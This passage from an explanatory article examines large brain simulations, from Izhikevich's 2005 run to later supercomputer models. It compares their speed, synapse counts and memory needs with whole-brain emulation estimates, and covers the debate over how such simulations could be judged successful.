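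Pronold and colleagues measured how activity in different areas varied together in the 2024 model and compared it with fMRI scans of 19 people. At first, when synapses between areas were about as strong as local ones, activity in different areas hardly varied together. They had to multiply the strength of the long-range synapses by 2.5 before the model's activity looked realistic. The irregularity of firing then matched almost exactly in the one area where they could compare spikes with recordings from epilepsy patients.

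| Similarity to human fMRI correlations | Original strength | Long-range synapses × 2.5 | One person compared with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of correlations | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Measure that includes their absolute size | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes the outcome as good agreement with both the spike and fMRI data. This is fair for the spikes but overstates the fMRI result, since one of the two fMRI scores went down. Some groups of neurons in the model were also almost silent, while others fired implausibly fast.

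These results make it harder to know why the 2008 model produced its fMRI-like clusters. Realistic numbers of neurons and synapses were not enough to produce them in 2024. Perhaps the 2008 model's long-range connections were relatively strong, or became so through STDP. Its reduced number of synapses per neuron may also have altered the correlations, as Pronold and colleagues warn.

The 2024 model does not test the other main findings either. Its random input is strong enough to make an isolated neuron fire 35 to 50 times a second, so the model cannot show whether a cortex sustains its own activity. Its synapses do not learn. Because its areas differ in their local circuits, it cannot isolate the white matter's contribution to regional rhythms.

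### Larger models and harder tests

Models with as many neurons as a human brain have not settled these questions either. Feng and colleagues cite a "digital brain" from 2024 with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. That is about 560 synapses per neuron, hardly more than in the 2008 model. According to Pronold and colleagues, its developers tuned it to reproduce recorded fMRI signals, so its agreement with those signals did not emerge from the anatomy in the way Izhikevich and Edelman claimed their model's results did.

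The model Feng and colleagues ran in 2026 has about 1,200 synapses per neuron. Like the 2024 cortical model, it uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, fixed synapses and random background input. They left out learning because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. They show spikes from only 5,638 neurons, in four small patches of the cortical area for touch, and judge by eye how a simulated epileptic state differs from a normal one. They acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI signals. Their paper is mainly about computing and contains less evidence of brain-like activity than the 2008 paper, whose network was 86,000 times smaller.

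All the comparisons so far concern a brain at rest. The 2008 model received no sights or sounds and controlled no behaviour, and Izhikevich and Edelman wrote that they were still checking how it responded to input. In his 2009 lecture abstract, Izhikevich promised results on simulated strokes, tumours and other damage, and on how sleep rhythms affect learning.

Reproducing responses to stimuli is a harder test of a model than reproducing resting activity, because the model has to produce the right spikes at the right time. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) applied this test to a model of the rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The model has 4.2 million neurons with detailed shapes and electrical properties, and 13.2 billion synapses. With a single set of parameters, it reproduced responses to stimuli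 with millisecond precision and the results of several laboratory experiments. But it covers eight subregions of one sensory system, so it cannot be used to check what Izhikevich and Edelman reported about rhythms and correlations across the whole cortex.

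## What the run measures as a benchmark for brain emulation

In a description that Gruber reproduces, the Neurosciences Institute called the 2005 run "a benchmark for the resources needed" to simulate models as large as the human brain. The run mainly measured processor time. One simulated second took fifty days, or 4.32 million seconds, so the slowdown factor (computer time divided by simulated time) was about 4.3 million. Sandberg and Bostrom give 4.2 million, which looks like a slip. The run used 27 processors, so each simulated second took about 1.2 × 10^8 processor-seconds, or 3.7 processor-years.

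### The cost of a synapse

Divided among 10^15 synapses, this comes to 1.2 × 10^−7 processor-seconds per synapse, or about 350 clock cycles on Izhikevich's 3-gigahertz machines. The model he and Edelman published in 2008 took a minute on 60 processors to simulate one second. That is 3,600 processor-seconds for almost half a billion synapses, or about 7 × 10^−6 per synapse, which is about 60 times as much.

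The 2008 program did more computation per synapse. Each compartment had at most 40 synapses, so the program solved at least one set of neuron equations for every 40 synapses. The 2005 program solved one for every 10,000 if its neurons were single points. The 2008 program also updated synaptic strengths as neurons fired, while the 2005 synapses were fixed. The 2005 program did extra arithmetic to generate connections, but evidently still did less computation per synapse overall.

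Solving the neuron equations can have taken only a small part of the 50 days. At 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, 10^11 neurons need 1.3 × 10^15 operations per simulated second, and the 27 processors ran for a total of about 3.5 × 10^17 clock cycles. Most of the time must have gone into generating connections, delivering spikes and moving data.

Nobody can work out what a single delivery cost, because Izhikevich did not report a firing rate. The philosopher Colombo (2016), in *Why build a virtual brain?*, puts the minimum number of spike deliveries in a simulated second at

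N × H × S,

where N is the number of neurons, H their average firing rate and S the number of synapses per neuron. At one spike per neuron per second, the 2005 run made 10^15 deliveries and had 350 cycles for each. At seven spikes it would have had only 50, which is tight for generating a target and adding the spike's effect to it. A low firing rate is therefore more likely, but this is a guess.

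The gap matters because a simulation takes longer when its neurons fire more. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that IBM researchers allowed for this in 2009 by stating their speed per hertz (here, one spike per neuron per second). Sandberg and Bostrom likewise suggested synaptic updates per second as a useful measure. If each delivered spike counts as one update, the 2005 run performed 230 million updates a second for every hertz of firing. A 2007 simulation with only 8 million Izhikevich neurons performed about 5 billion updates a second on 4,096 processors.

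### The forecast for 2016

TCU 360 reported Izhikevich's prediction that he and his colleagues might simulate a brain-sized model in real time by 2016, with just under a million processors. The newspaper did not explain the number, but it is possible to reconstruct it. Real time would have required 27 × 4.32 million, or about 117 million, of the processors he used in 2005. If processors double in speed every 18 months, seven doublings take ten and a half years, from October 2005 to April 2016, and make each processor 128 times faster:

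117 million ÷ 128 ≈ 910,000.

Izhikevich may have reasoned differently, but the match with "just under 1 million" is close. By the same rule, a cluster of 27 processors would have needed 22 doublings and would not have reached real time until around 2038.

The forecast did not come true. In 2013, a network with about 1% as many synapses as the 2005 model ran about 2,500 times slower than real time on Japan's K computer, then one of the fastest in the world. In 2023, Lu and colleagues reported that a network with 5% as many synapses as the 2005 model ran 65 times slower than real time.

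Enough processors were available, as Feng and colleagues showed by using 11.2 million cores in 2026, but clock rates no longer rose as they had before. IBM researchers whom Colombo quotes were already writing in 2012 that clock rates were getting harder to raise. The forecast, at least in this reconstruction, also assumes that a program can divide its work among 910,000 processors as easily as among 27. In practice, the processors have to exchange spikes, and the traffic between them grows with their number.

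### Comparing later runs

Lu and colleagues surveyed earlier simulations, and the figures for IBM and the K computer in this table come from them.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Slowdown | Neuron model | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 4.3 million | Probably single point | Generated |
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 643 per Hz | Single point | Stored |
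| IBM, 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 388 | Single point | Stored |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.9 billion | 11.1 trillion | 2,482 | Single point | Stored |
| Digital Twin Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 | Single point | Stored (disputed) |
| Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 | Many compartments | Unclear |
| LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not stated | Single point | Stored or generated |
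| JUPITER, planned | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Not yet run | Single point | Stored |

Lu and colleagues list an average firing rate of 19.1 Hz for the 2009 run, which at that rate would have run about 12,000 times slower than real time. Their own run, the Digital Twin Brain, took 65 seconds per simulated second at 7 Hz and 119 at 30 Hz. They describe tables that hold the source, type and strength of every synapse, whereas *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* states that the simulator does not store individual synapses. The Digital Twin Brain's graphics processors (GPUs) had 224 terabytes of memory, which is less than five bytes per synapse and barely enough to identify the source, so the tables may have been compressed or partly kept in the machines' ordinary memory.

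The Fugaku run simulated a mouse cortex. The Allen Institute, which took part in the work, describes the simulated neurons as biophysical. According to a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), the run was 32 times slower than real time. For LineShine, Feng and colleagues report that the main computation took about 2,900 seconds, but they do not say how much brain activity it covered.

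The December 2025 paper on scalable construction presents a network as large as the human cortex on the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany as an estimate, although the news site Futurism reported that researchers had demonstrated one. To make such estimates, the researchers had four processes each build its share of a much larger network, without simulating any activity, and measured the memory and time this took. They ran their simulations on another machine, Leonardo, using up to 1,024 GPUs with about 225,000 neurons on each, for a total of up to 230 million.

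Ranking the runs by number of neurons would put the Fugaku model last, although it represents each cell in the most detail. It would also put a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, run on the K computer, far ahead of IBM's 2009 run, which had 1.6 billion. But at the 85 synapses per neuron that Lu and colleagues give for the cerebellum, the cerebellum model would have fewer than 6 trillion synapses, compared with 8.9 trillion in IBM's run.

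A volunteer project called Artificial Intelligence System pursued a high neuron count further than anyone else. The company behind it, Intelligence Realm, set out in 2007 to recreate the 2005 run and to disprove Izhikevich's forecast, which it took to mean that real-time simulation was impossible before 2016. Volunteers lent their home computers through BOINC, a system that distributes parts of a large calculation over the Internet. The project used the computationally demanding Hodgkin–Huxley model and announced 100 billion simulated neurons in July 2008 and more than 700 billion by April 2009.

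That is seven times as many neurons as Izhikevich simulated, and more than any run in the table. But the milestones counted neurons, not synapses or seconds of network activity. Home computers can work through separate neurons at their own pace and add up the total, but neurons in a network have to exchange spikes every few simulated milliseconds, which would be extremely slow over the Internet. The project's website disappeared after November 2010.

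Counting synapses as well is better, but computing time also depends on how they are arranged. Lu and colleagues found that a network in which each small region connected only to two neighbours ran much faster than one with wiring based on brain scans, even with the same numbers of neurons, synapses and GPUs. A later simulation on the K computer had more than twice as many synapses as the 2013 run there and used fewer nodes, yet it took 322 seconds per simulated second instead of 2,482. It used about 22 times less processor time per synapse, probably in part because its neurons connected according to distance, which keeps most spikes local. The 2005 run therefore measured the computing time that one program needed for one kind of network. Other programs could need far more or far less time to simulate a brain-sized network.

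The 2005 figures also omit energy use. Popular Science (2013) reported that IBM had simulated 530 billion neurons in November 2012, 1,500 times slower than real time, on a supercomputer that drew 8 megawatts. Each simulated second therefore took 12 billion joules, compared with 20 joules per second for a human brain, based on Colombo's figure of 20 watts.

### What an emulation would need

Sandberg and Bostrom judged the 2005 run unsuited to emulation because it stored no connections. They also estimated what an emulation would require at different levels of detail, and their estimates show which of those requirements the run could measure.

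*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* estimates that simulating a network of simple spiking neurons with 10^15 connections in real time takes 10^18 operations per second, though multiplying the factors in its own table gives 10^19. The 27 processors spent 3.5 × 10^17 clock cycles on each simulated second. At roughly one operation per cycle, that is 3 to 30 times less than the roadmap's figures. The roadmap's memory estimate is 8,000 terabytes, about 130,000 times the 60 gigabytes in the Institute's later cluster. The run therefore gives a rough idea of the processing a simple brain-sized network needs, but not of the memory, because the program was designed to avoid needing that much.

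The processing figure holds only if simple neuron models are enough for brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's next level of detail divides the brain's neurons into 10^15 compartments and requires 10^22 operations per second. Izhikevich's cluster, again at one operation per cycle, would have taken about 3,900 years to simulate one second of brain activity at this level. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if this level sufficed. Including the brain's proteins would raise the processing requirement another ten-thousandfold.

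Memory and communication have since become the main constraints. The part of LineShine that Feng and colleagues used can in theory perform 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second, but their simulation sustained about 1% of that. One reason is that spikes travel between processors in messages averaging 357 bytes, which would use only about 4% of a network link's capacity. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) also concludes that memory capacity and the connections between processors now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does.

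To fill that memory, researchers would have to map one particular brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of reconstructing a neuron's connections has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original map of the roundworm *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a path to mapping a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, which would be far less per neuron.

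Such maps already exist for fruit flies. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems presented a simulated fly whose 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses followed the wiring of a real fly's brain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). It walked and groomed in a simulated body but could not form memories, because its synapses did not change. The 2005 model had about 700,000 times as many neurons, but the fly is closer to an emulation because its connections are those of an actual animal and its behaviour can be compared with that of living flies.

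### How to tell whether a simulation succeeds

The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung argued in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American, that large brain simulations lack a well-defined criterion of success. Dharmendra Modha of IBM had presented the 2009 run in the table as a simulation of a cat's brain, and Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, had called it a scam because its neurons were too simple. Seung replied that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain, and he asked how anyone could know that Markram's own, more detailed model was better. Testing whether people can tell a simulation from the original would show whether a simulation succeeds only once the two are already close, and researchers need to know before then whether they are getting closer.

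Seung did not mention Izhikevich, but his objection applies at least as strongly to the 2005 run, whose rhythms are weak evidence that it worked like a brain. Seung also criticized Markram's model for connecting neurons at random wherever their branches met, because researchers had already found violations of that rule in real brains. The 2005 run also used random wiring, so it is open to a similar criticism.

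He also thought a wiring map would not be enough. Biologists had long had one for *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, but nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system. They lacked good models of its neurons, and the map did not show which synapses were excitatory and which were inhibitory. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the worm's wiring now reproduce some of its behaviours.

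Colombo defends large simulations on different grounds. He doubts that we learn much from most of them about how brains produce intelligent behaviour, but he thinks we can learn about computers. His example is IBM's 2012 run with 65 billion neurons, whose wiring was modelled on a macaque's brain. The researchers found that the program kept almost all its efficiency as they added processors, and they measured how much slower than a brain it ran. Such results can help engineers design chips that work more like neurons. On this view, a simulation needs only as much biological realism as its purpose requires, so Markram's complaint about simple neurons doesn't count against these runs.

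Learning how a program scales is a good reason for the IBM run, but a weaker one for the 2005 run. To measure scaling, researchers have to run the program at several sizes or on different numbers of processors and publish the timings. Izhikevich reported the speed of one network size on one cluster and did not publish his code with the result. Engineers can learn that 27 ordinary processors were enough to simulate a network with 10^15 synapses at all, which was surprising in 2005, but they can't learn where the program spent its time or how to make it faster.

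Colombo also argues that the main challenge in building brain-like computers is finding general principles that make flexible behaviour possible, rather than adding biological detail. He points to Spaun, a 2012 model with 2.5 million neurons that could perform tasks involving perception, learning from rewards and reasoning. Izhikevich's network was 40,000 times larger but performed no task. The developers of today's leading AI systems did not build them by simulating brains.

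Some neuroscientists still expect size itself to matter. Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) argue that large-scale simulations will probably be indispensable for connecting the activity of single neurons to that of whole brain systems. According to Futurism, Markus Diesmann, who works on the JUPITER project, told New Scientist that large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones". If so, brain-sized simulations could answer questions that smaller ones cannot, but researchers would still need recordings from real brains to check the answers.

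Zanichelli and colleagues write that no method has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Datasets that combine the wiring and activity of the same individual are extremely rare, and researchers cannot yet work out a neuron's function from its connections alone. Most models also leave out neuromodulation by chemicals such as dopamine.

Seung's objection also still applies. Researchers now have the first standardised tests of how well a model predicts future neural activity, but Zanichelli and colleagues find no agreed criteria for judging an emulation. They want tests that also cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interference, such as switching particular neurons on or off. They also consider it an open question which biological details an emulation needs, from individual proteins to the glial cells that surround neurons.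 They recommend answering this question first in *C. elegans*, larval zebrafish and fruit flies by measuring wiring, activity and molecules in the same animals.
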